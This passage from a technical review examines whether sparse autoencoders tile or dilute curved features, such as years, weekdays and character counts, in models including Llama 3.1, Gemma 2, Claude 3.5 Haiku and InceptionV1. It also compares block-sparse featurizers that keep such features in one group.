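Bhalla and colleagues applied this check to L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with widths of 32,768 and 65,536. Matryoshka is a variant of BatchTopK that trains several nested dictionaries at once. The TopK types had budgets of 64, 128 or 256 active latents, the JumpReLU SAEs had the same numbers as targets, and the L1 SAEs used $\lambda$ between 0.03 and 0.1. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, the variance explained levelled off well beyond the embedding dimension.

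Bhalla and colleagues analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the layer's activations. Of the 25 SAEs they list for these five types, 16 pass, but only two of those are L1 SAEs. These two have the same width, but the one with $\lambda=0.1$ explains 96% of the variance and the one with $\lambda=0.03$ explains 87%. A heavier L1 penalty should lower the variance explained, so the L1 results need some caution.

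The procedure for choosing which latents to keep can also delay the plateau, because it removes each chosen atom's direction from the data before picking the next. On a circle with a perfect dense code, it might pick "right" and then "up". Those two directions span the plane, so nothing remains after they are removed. "Left" and "down" then look useless, although without them the code explains only half the variance. Real activations also vary in other ways, so the procedure would next pick atoms that describe that variation, and it might add the two missing latents late.

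At each step, a fairer procedure would add the latent whose own activations reduce the error most. The counts in the table assume this kind of selection. The late plateau in Llama is therefore weaker evidence against a dense code than it first appears.

The prompts can also raise the count. The 420 weekday prompts state a time as well as a day, so some of the variance is unrelated to the weekday circle, and latents that describe the time of day add to the total. Averaging over manifolds hides such differences. It also mixes shapes with different embedding dimensions, such as a line for temperature and a helix for years.

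### Where each latent fires

Plotting a latent's activation against position on the manifold gives its tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. If the latents tile the manifold cleanly, their curves form a row of narrow bumps, each overlapping only its neighbors. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each SAE's ten strongest latents against the year. Each latent was active over a limited range of years, its activation changed smoothly, and several latents covered the same range. In Goodfire's example from the temperature manifold, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and another, labelled for extreme heat, fires at the other.

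Whether a latent looks local depends on which coordinate the researcher plots. Most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the decade and others that respond to the last digit of the year, which fire once every ten years. A last-digit latent plotted against the year has about 20 separate bumps across the whole range, so a measure of how widely its active points are spread would class it as global. But if the model also places the year on a circle with a period of ten, as in the number helix, the latent covers one short arc of that circle.

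Requiring a minimum firing rate can exclude narrow tiles. In their synthetic benchmark, Bhalla and colleagues counted a latent as serving a manifold only if it fired on at least 10% of the manifold's points. In a two-neighbour tiling of a circle with 24 latents, each latent fires on 8.3% of the points, so this rule would count none of them, but it would count all 24 latents of the diluted code. The count can therefore fall as a tiling becomes finer.

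The weekday maps described earlier, with angular boundaries for TopK and flat ones for L1, also show that latents pick out individual days. But the maps cannot show overlap, because each point gets the colour of its most active latent, however many others are active there. The dense code would appear as four clean quarters of a circle, and the diluted code as 24 narrow wedges. Counting how many of the manifold's latents are active at each point would show the overlap. At a typical point, two are active in the dense code and in the tiling, and 12 in the diluted code.

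Weekdays are a further problem because they may not form a continuous feature. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) fits a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday representations and measures how sensitive the model is at points along it. The model is more sensitive between the days than at them, in a pattern that repeats seven times. Since the activations a model produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, this suggests that the points between the days do not represent intermediate values.

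The evidence isn't conclusive. The paper acknowledges that the pattern could be specific to how it draws the curve, and that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a model produces. Two other results favor a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies on the Tuesday side of Monday, and Bhalla and colleagues found that moving activations from one day's average to the next changed the model's output smoothly.

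If a day-of-the-week feature has only seven states, an SAE with one latent per day describes it exactly rather than dividing up a curve, but the latents' tuning curves look just like those of a tiling. Years, temperatures and character counts make better tests because one latent has to cover many neighbouring values.

Retraining from a new random start can also help separate the two cases. On an evenly filled circle, rotating all the atoms together leaves the loss unchanged, so each run should put the tiles in new places. Seven discrete states should instead give the same seven latents each time. The test is less clear when some parts of the curve are much more common than others, since the tiles may settle in the same places every time.

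### How similar the atoms are

Adjacent narrow tiles on a curve have atoms that point in similar directions, so decoder similarity is a quick first check for tiling. It can be computed from the trained weights alone, without knowing the manifold. The usual measure is the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues ran this check on Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were much higher than random directions would give, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97. The researchers looked more closely at these latents in one SAE, which had about 262,000 latents in total, and found that the nearest neighbour of each was dead, meaning that it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. A dead latent cannot cover part of a curve, so these pairs are not evidence of tiling.

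The live latents in these pairs were unusual in that many of them fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold of digits or letters during training, until two latents came so close together that the L0 penalty killed one of them. They have no evidence for this, although they could look for it in checkpoints saved during training.

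The second case was an L1 SAE with 7,680 latents, trained on a layer of InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of its atoms had very high cosine similarity with their nearest neighbours. These atoms could be tiles, or they could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. Comparing the inputs on which each latent in a pair fires could distinguish the two, because duplicates fire on the same inputs, while tiles fire on neighbouring inputs and overlap only at the border.

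A lack of very similar atoms doesn't rule out tiling either. On a circle with $n$ evenly spaced atoms, the cosine between neighbours is $\cos(2\pi/n)$, which exceeds 0.97 only when $n$ is at least 26. In the allocation example in the previous section, a circle 1,000 times as frequent as its competitor received 9 atoms under L1 and 19 under L0, so neighbouring atoms would have cosines of 0.77 and 0.95, respectively. Even 200 atoms on an ordinary sphere are about 15 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.96. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence against very fine tilings of curves but is consistent with moderate ones.

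Similarity between atoms also works poorly for finding all the latents that belong to one manifold. The atoms of a dense code may be at right angles, and atoms from distant parts of a tiled curve can point in unrelated or opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues took the three strongest latents in Llama for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and found that decoder cosines did not group the nine latents by manifold. Engels and colleagues did find the weekday circle by grouping similar atoms, so the method can succeed, but the groups it finds may be incomplete.

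### Which latents fire together

Latents in a clean tiling rarely fire together, since a point on one stretch of the curve isn't on another, whereas latents in a dense code share most of their inputs. Counting how often two latents fire together can mislead, however, because latents for unrelated concepts may fire together if both are common or both tend to fire with a third latent.

Bhalla and colleagues deal with this by fitting a pairwise Ising model, which originally came from the physics of magnets. They record each latent as $s_i=+1$ if it is active and $s_i=-1$ if not, and model the probability of a whole pattern of active latents as

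$$p(s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. Given the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent.

They then average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in a group, giving a number between $-1$ and $+1$. A dense code should have about $K$ latents and an average near $+1$. A group with many more latents than $K$ and an average near $-1$ is a clean tiling. A large group with an average closer to zero is diluted. They do not specify exact cutoffs.

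When latents cannot be negative, even a perfect dense code can have some negative couplings. In the four-latent code for a circle, "left" and "right" never fire together, and neither do "up" and "down", so those two pairs have negative couplings. If the circle is present on only a few inputs, the other four pairs have positive couplings, because those latents fire only when the circle is there. The average sign is then $(4-2)/6$, or 0.33. In the 16-atom tiling, the 16 pairs of neighbours fire together and the other 104 pairs exclude each other, so the average is $-0.73$. The two codes are still easy to tell apart, but a cutoff near $+1$ would miss the dense one.

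Mutual exclusion can have causes other than tiling. Discrete alternatives, such as the seven days, exclude each other whether or not they lie on a curve. A TopK encoder adds some exclusion because only k latents can fire on each input. The model corrects only for latents in the dictionary, so two concepts may still have a positive coupling if they share a cause, such as a topic, that has no latent.

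Ising couplings grouped the nine Llama latents by manifold more clearly than decoder cosines or activation correlations did. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires when another does, also grouped them more clearly than those two. Bhalla and colleagues also ran the method without labels on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and a budget of 64. They divided the latents into communities with strong couplings of either sign and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, along with a new group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the couplings.

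For Llama, they conclude that the SAEs dilute manifolds rather than tile them cleanly. They cite the late plateau, overlapping tuning curves, and mixed positive and negative couplings within groups. The plateau is the weakest evidence because of how they selected atoms. Overlapping tuning curves also occur in a clean two-neighbour tiling, so they don't establish dilution on their own. The mixed couplings are better evidence, and together the three make a compact dense code unlikely. It is harder to judge how far the SAEs are from a clean tiling without the number of latents active at each point on each manifold.

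### A character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest example of tiling in a language model comes from a study of line breaks. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to track the number of characters in the current line to predict where it will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one set of latents.

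Ten of these latents track the character count. One fires when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it has about 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, which is probably why ten latents are enough to cover 150 characters. If they were all spaced about 10 characters apart, like the two above, it would take about 15.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Activations rebuilt from just the ten latents follow this curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. When the researchers replaced the activation's position in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of where to break the line.

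The tuning curves identify this as a tiling. A dense code would typically have the same group of about six latents active for every count, whereas here two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and they change along the line. Counting latents would not have been enough, because a dense code with $K=6$ may use up to 12 latents and the curve has only ten. Decoder cosines are high between neighbouring atoms, negative between atoms further apart, and positive again between atoms further apart still, so a method that groups atoms by cosine alone could split this family.

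Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten latents and the continuous curve to be two valid descriptions of the same thing. The count can be described by which latents are active and their values, or by a position along the curve, for which the latents provide approximate local coordinates. The model's computations can be simpler to describe using curves. For example, one attention head compares the current count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other. Described through latents, the same step becomes a large set of interactions between count latents and line-width latents. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax", but say they would probably not have found the curve without the latents.

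They found that dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, which they take as a sign that the SAE-style dictionary does not keep dividing this curve as it grows. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the positions of the tiles. By contrast, the allocation model for a circle predicts that the circle slowly gains tiles as dictionaries get much wider. Some latents did split, but along another variable. Three latents fired at about 20 to 45 characters, one for all line widths, one mainly for long lines, and one mainly near the end of the line.

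### How far the evidence points to the penalty

None of these studies changes only the sparsity penalty on a real model. The Llama study comes closest, since its SAEs use the same layer, training set, optimiser and two widths. But its five SAE types differ in encoder as well as objective, and the main curve averages over all of them. Localised latents in every type fit the calculations for L1, L0 and a crowded TopK budget. They would fit equally well with a shared cause, such as a one-step linear encoder or too little training.

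An L0 penalty discourages overlap much more strongly than L1, so a well-trained JumpReLU SAE should dilute a manifold less than an L1 SAE does. Plotting the variance explained separately for each type, at similar reconstruction error, would show whether this happens. Training the JumpReLU SAEs for longer would make the result more convincing, because their training method may converge slowly.

The nearest-neighbour results also fit the calculations. The Gemma Scope SAEs, trained with an L0 penalty, had few live latents with nearly identical atoms, and the L1 SAE on InceptionV1 had many. However, Gemma is a language model and InceptionV1 is an image network, and the Gemma SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined has about 34 times as many latents as the InceptionV1 SAE. Any of these differences might explain the contrast. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionary sizes, not penalties.

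The 2026 studies provide only indirect evidence on this question. Zaher and colleagues compared 844 SAEs on real models, but all of them were JumpReLU SAEs, so their results concern width and geometry. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a feature must split when a fixed budget allows fewer active latents than its subspace has dimensions and the error must be low. This supports the TopK calculation for a crowded budget, but it doesn't establish whether the Llama SAEs were crowded, because no one knows how many features share their 64 to 256 active latents.

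Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give a reason to doubt that the penalty on single latents fully explains tiling. They studied a dictionary that activates whole groups of directions, the type Fel and colleagues used to recover InceptionV1's curve feature in a single group. Such a dictionary is not penalized for using several directions in a group at once, yet it still split features to some extent. A different rule for selecting the active groups reduced the splitting significantly, which suggests that the selection step contributes to it.

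A controlled test would train two SAEs on one layer of a real model with the same tokens, width, initial weights and JumpReLU encoder. Only the penalty would differ, with one SAE using the sum of activations and the other the number of active latents. The researchers would choose $\lambda$ for each penalty so that the reconstruction errors match, then report how many latents represent each known manifold and how many are active at each point on it. If the penalty causes the dilution, the SAE with the count penalty should have fewer latents active at each point. If both SAEs dilute the manifold equally, the cause is more likely to be the encoder or the training.

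## Choosing a penalty that does not reward tiling

Every penalty considered so far applies to latents one at a time, so a feature that needs several latents at once incurs a high penalty. The alternative is to divide the latents into fixed groups, or blocks, and penalise each block as a whole. An active block can then use all of its latents in any proportion.

### The circle as one block

Take a block of two perpendicular atoms that span the circle's plane, and let its latents be negative as well as positive. At angle $\theta$ the latents are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and the reconstruction is exact. A group penalty replaces the sum of the two activations with the length of the block's code,

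$$\|z_g\|=\sqrt{z_{1}^2+z_{2}^2},$$

which is 1 at every point of the circle. Because the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, the length of the code always equals the length of the vector that the block adds to the reconstruction. The triangle inequality therefore applies to blocks as it did to single latents, and the lengths of the active blocks must add up to at least $\|x\|$. Two latents in one block reach this minimum at every point, while separate latents only approach it as their number grows. Adding another block to the same plane cannot lower the loss.

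A penalty on the number of active blocks leads to the same conclusion. One active block reconstructs the circle without error, so the loss is $\lambda$. The table compares one block with separate non-negative latents on a circle of radius 1. Its figures, and any below without a named source, are direct calculations with the best possible codes.

| What the sparsity rule limits | 4 latents | 24 latents | Unlimited latents | One block of 2 atoms |
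|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations, or of block lengths, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.1224 | 0.0980 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Number of active latents or blocks, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.1729 | 0.1057 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| One active latent or block, no penalty | 0.182 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The block also works when the feature's strength varies, where the ReLU encoder failed. Under the length penalty, the best code points in the same direction as the exact one and is shorter by $\lambda/2$. A linear encoder followed by this shortening computes this code at every strength. For strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the block's average loss at $\lambda=0.1$ is 0.1225, while the loss of a ReLU SAE of any width stays above 0.151.

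The length penalty does not discourage duplicates, however. Two blocks that span the same plane can each reconstruct part of a point without increasing the penalty, just as two identical atoms can under L1. A count penalty adds $\lambda$ for the second block.

### Blocks of the wrong size

One block can reconstruct a feature exactly only if it has at least as many atoms as the feature has embedding dimensions. The four-frequency curve has $K=8$ embedding dimensions, so blocks of two atoms can reconstruct it exactly only by using four blocks at once, at a loss of $4\lambda$. Ten such blocks can instead each fit a tenth of the curve, with one active at a time and an average error below 0.01. At $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.40 for exact reconstruction and about 0.11 for the ten blocks, so the penalty again rewards tiling, now with flat pieces instead of single directions.

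A block that is too large can absorb parts of unrelated features, because once the block is active, using its spare directions adds nothing to a count penalty. The ideal size is the feature's embedding dimension, which varies between features and is not known before training.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues build networks of this kind and call them block-sparse featurizers. They assume the model from the L0 section, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. The most probable code under that model minimizes an objective with a fixed penalty for each active block, so they call block sparsity the matched prior for such activations. Finding the best set of blocks is intractable in general, so they propose three approximations.

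The vanilla version has a linear encoder with its own weights and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest codes. The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest, but it constrains the atoms within each block to be perpendicular and of length one, and its encoder reuses the decoder's atoms, multiplied by one learned scale. The group lasso version has no fixed $k$. It subtracts a learned threshold from the length of each block's code, turns off any block whose code is shorter than the threshold, and adds the length penalty to the loss. In practice, Fel and colleagues apply that penalty only while too many blocks are active.

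None of the three uses a ReLU, which would confine the circle's block to a quarter of its plane. Allowing negative codes also seems to matter in training. SMixAE, an earlier method with multidimensional units, recovered 0.71 of the variance of known features in a synthetic test. Removing its rectifier and selecting whole blocks by length raised this to 0.85.

That test used 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds, with four present in each data point. For each feature, Fel and colleagues found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured $R^2$, the share of variance in the feature's contribution that this block alone reconstructed. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A reconstruction given the true subspaces scored 0.99, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

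The SAE was allowed as many atoms per feature as the feature has embedding dimensions, and its latents could be negative, so two of its atoms could have captured a whole circle. Its low score therefore comes from how it divided the features. But the data came from the model that block sparsity assumes, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. The test also included no feature with more than three embedding dimensions.

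### Choosing the block size by counting bits

Real activations have no known features to score against, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose the block size. When Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv3, an image model, the error fell whenever they enlarged the blocks, added more of them or let more be active. They instead used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy. This includes the bits for identifying the active blocks, for their code values, for the remaining error, and for each token's share of the dictionary.

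Blocks need fewer bits for the first part. Identifying $k$ active blocks out of $G$ takes $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ bits. With $b$ atoms per block, identifying the same active atoms as separate latents would take $\log_2\binom{Gb}{kb}$ bits. For 4,096 blocks of three atoms with 16 blocks active, the blocks take 148 bits and the separate latents would take 449.

To set the accuracy, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations until simple predictors trained on them got worse. This happened at a loss of about 20% of the variance for image classification and segmentation, but only about 10% for depth estimation. At the 20% level, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four atoms. The best size for the vanilla version was between one and three, and since a block of one atom is an ordinary SAE, the advantage of blocks is less clear. The minima are shallow, and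 Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular size.

The saving on identifying blocks doesn't explain these minima, because each curve keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while the blocks grow. The SAE at the start of a curve therefore needs the same 148 bits to identify its active latents as the block code needs to identify its active blocks, but it has fewer atoms. Larger blocks help by reducing the remaining error, until the extra code values and the larger dictionary take more bits than they save. Comparing SAEs and block codes with equal numbers of atoms and active coordinates would test the identification argument more directly.

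Fel and colleagues also measured how much of each block the data used. Their measure, stable rank, is the total variance of a block's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. On DINOv3 the average settled between two and four, even when the blocks had 16 atoms. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), 16-atom blocks trained on MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots, had an average stable rank of about 5.3.

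### The curve detectors as one block

Fel and colleagues also trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 on InceptionV1, where neurons and SAE latents both tile curve orientation. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation.

As the orientation turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. About 59% of its variance lies in a component that repeats once per turn, 18% in one that repeats twice and 12% in one that repeats three times. Earlier work found some curve neurons that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest these neurons respond to the component that repeats twice, a connection that is hard to see from the separate latents.

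A large enough set of such components can describe any loop, so they checked whether the block had created them. They kept the once-per-turn part of the input, replaced the rest with noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third components then carried 0.04% each. These components carry 26% and 17% in the raw curve response, so the block weakens them but does not create them.

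Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents are an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. The block shows that one unit can represent the whole curve, but the network's own neurons also tile it, and the SAE cannot have caused that.

This block also shows why a low stable rank is a poor guide to block size. If each component's variance is split evenly between its two directions, the strongest direction carries about 30% of the total, which gives a stable rank of 3.4. But the three main components span six dimensions, so a block of three or four atoms would have to leave out some of those dimensions or share the curve with other blocks.

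### Features that still split

Even blocks of the right size do not always keep a feature together. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained Grassmannian featurizers on synthetic data much like the data above. They used 256 blocks of three atoms for 128 features, with four active blocks for the four features present, settings that should have suited the method perfectly. Across ten runs that differed only in random seed, some features each stayed in a single block in one run but split across two in another. Every feature ended up in a single block in at least one run, so none was impossible to capture.

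When two blocks shared a feature, their subspaces were nearly perpendicular and each held a different part of the feature's variation. When latents tile a circle, by contrast, each covers a different arc. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both blocks settle on the feature early in training and that each then learns mainly from the points on which it is active, which reinforces their differences, but they say they do not fully understand the effect.

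Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splitting. Raising the budget from four active blocks to eight made it worse, with every feature splitting. The TopK calculation for the circle is consistent with this, because a fixed budget does not reward leaving part of it unused.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one already chosen. If two blocks later overlap heavily, the one that has won more of these contests keeps the feature permanently. On data where some features tended to occur together, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

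Jerpelea and Ananthram also found single blocks that had absorbed as many as three one-dimensional features, as one would expect when a block has spare directions. Mixing blocks of one, two and three atoms, which should have solved this, failed under all four selection rules they tried. Plain TopK mostly selected the larger blocks because their codes had larger norms. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size led to one-atom blocks being selected too often. Subtracting a penalty for size also failed, as did a JumpReLU version with a count penalty.

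A correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than the one training found, so the problem here is the optimiser, not the objective. Once a block has learned a feature, moving that feature to another block raises the loss for a long stretch of training.

### Language models, labels and a variational method

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tries another way to fit the size, using a method called SASA that selects whole groups but adds a nuclear-norm penalty to push each group to use fewer directions. In Mistral 7B, 12 latents dominated the representation of months in an ordinary SAE, compared with two groups in SASA. The average activations for the 12 months formed a complete ring in calendar order within the larger group. Absorption also fell in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but reconstruction was worse on GPT-2 at matched budgets.

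The result for months is useful evidence because Fel and colleagues worked on vision models and suspect that plain block sparsity would be the wrong prior for language and video. The months fit block sparsity fairly well, though they occupied two groups instead of one. A single calendar feature is weak evidence of how many features in a language model are like it.

Labels can also keep more of a feature in one block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) starts from the vanilla version and uses outlines of objects in photographs to initialise some blocks and train them to respond to particular kinds of object. With 4,096 blocks on DINOv3, a single block reconstructed 42.8% of the difference between an object's activations and those of its surroundings, up from 21.4% without guidance, but the overall variance explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%.

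In a separate comparison with 75 blocks, AI reviewers judged whether pairs of image patches that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. They judged that the pairs did in 93.4% of cases with guidance, 59.9% without it, and 67.9% when the vanilla version had the same object losses but not the new initialisation or loss weighting. On synthetic manifolds, every block assigned to a known feature recovered it with an $R^2$ above 0.90. However, the method needs labelled examples. The image results also do not measure tiling directly, because an object category is not necessarily a curve in activation space.

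*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with no sparsity weight to choose. It adapts the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent. Latents that an input does not need turn into random noise, and a gate based on the variance removes that noise before it reaches the decoder. Lu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small decoder noise, the best solution uses as many active latents as the manifold has intrinsic dimensions. The proof assumes that each data point lies on one of several manifolds, rather than being a sum of points from several. It also allows a nonlinear decoder, which can map one latent onto a circle. With the linear decoder of an ordinary SAE, a circle needs at least two latents.

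On activations from a Pythia language model, their method had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, while a TopK SAE had an error of 45.1 with an average of 30. These averages do not show how either method divided any curved feature.

### The case for keeping ordinary SAEs

A latent that covers a short stretch of a curve can be easy to name, and a name like "cold weather" or "about 45 characters into the line" gives the feature's rough position without further analysis. With a block, the length of the code shows only how strongly the feature is present. The feature's position is in the individual coordinates, which have no fixed meaning because rotating the block's atoms and code together changes neither the reconstruction nor the code's length. A researcher has to choose axes, usually by principal component analysis, and then work out what the resulting shape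 represents.

Whether blocks give a simpler description also depends on how one counts them. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* instructs a robot model to pick up one of two objects, then searches for the smallest set of features that, when edited, makes it reach for the other. The paper runs this search at three places in the model, with blocks of three atoms and with SAE latents. Replacing the relevant activations outright gives a reference effect, and each score is the share of that effect that the edits reproduced in new scenes.

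| What the edited activations represent | Blocks edited | Coordinates in those blocks | Effect reproduced | SAE latents edited | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 2.2 | 6.5 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| The object's appearance | 20.4 | 61 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| The target's location | 1.0 | 3 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer units in two of the three cases but more coordinates in all three. The SAE latents also reproduced much more of the effect on appearance. Other measurements in the same work favour blocks. For example, a single block usually predicted the robot's state better than a single latent did, although a three-atom block gives the predictor three numbers and a latent gives it one.

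Another option is to train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that SAEs fragment a manifold's geometry more than they lose it, but point out that regrouping the pieces takes a separate analysis and extra computation. They also think block sparsity is unlikely to be the right assumption everywhere.

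Jerpelea and Ananthram measured how well regrouping SAE latents recovers synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, single latents had an average $R^2$ of 0.36. Grouping latents that fired together raised this to 0.60–0.65, depending on the method, while a block-sparse featurizer with the same number of parameters reached 0.77. When the features tended to occur together, the block-sparse featurizer stayed at 0.77, but the regrouped latents fell to 0.41–0.59.

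Once an SAE is trained, regrouping its latents takes less compute than training a new one, and it keeps the named latents. Regrouping is least reliable for features that share a context, which is common in language. For example, days and months often appear in the same sentence.
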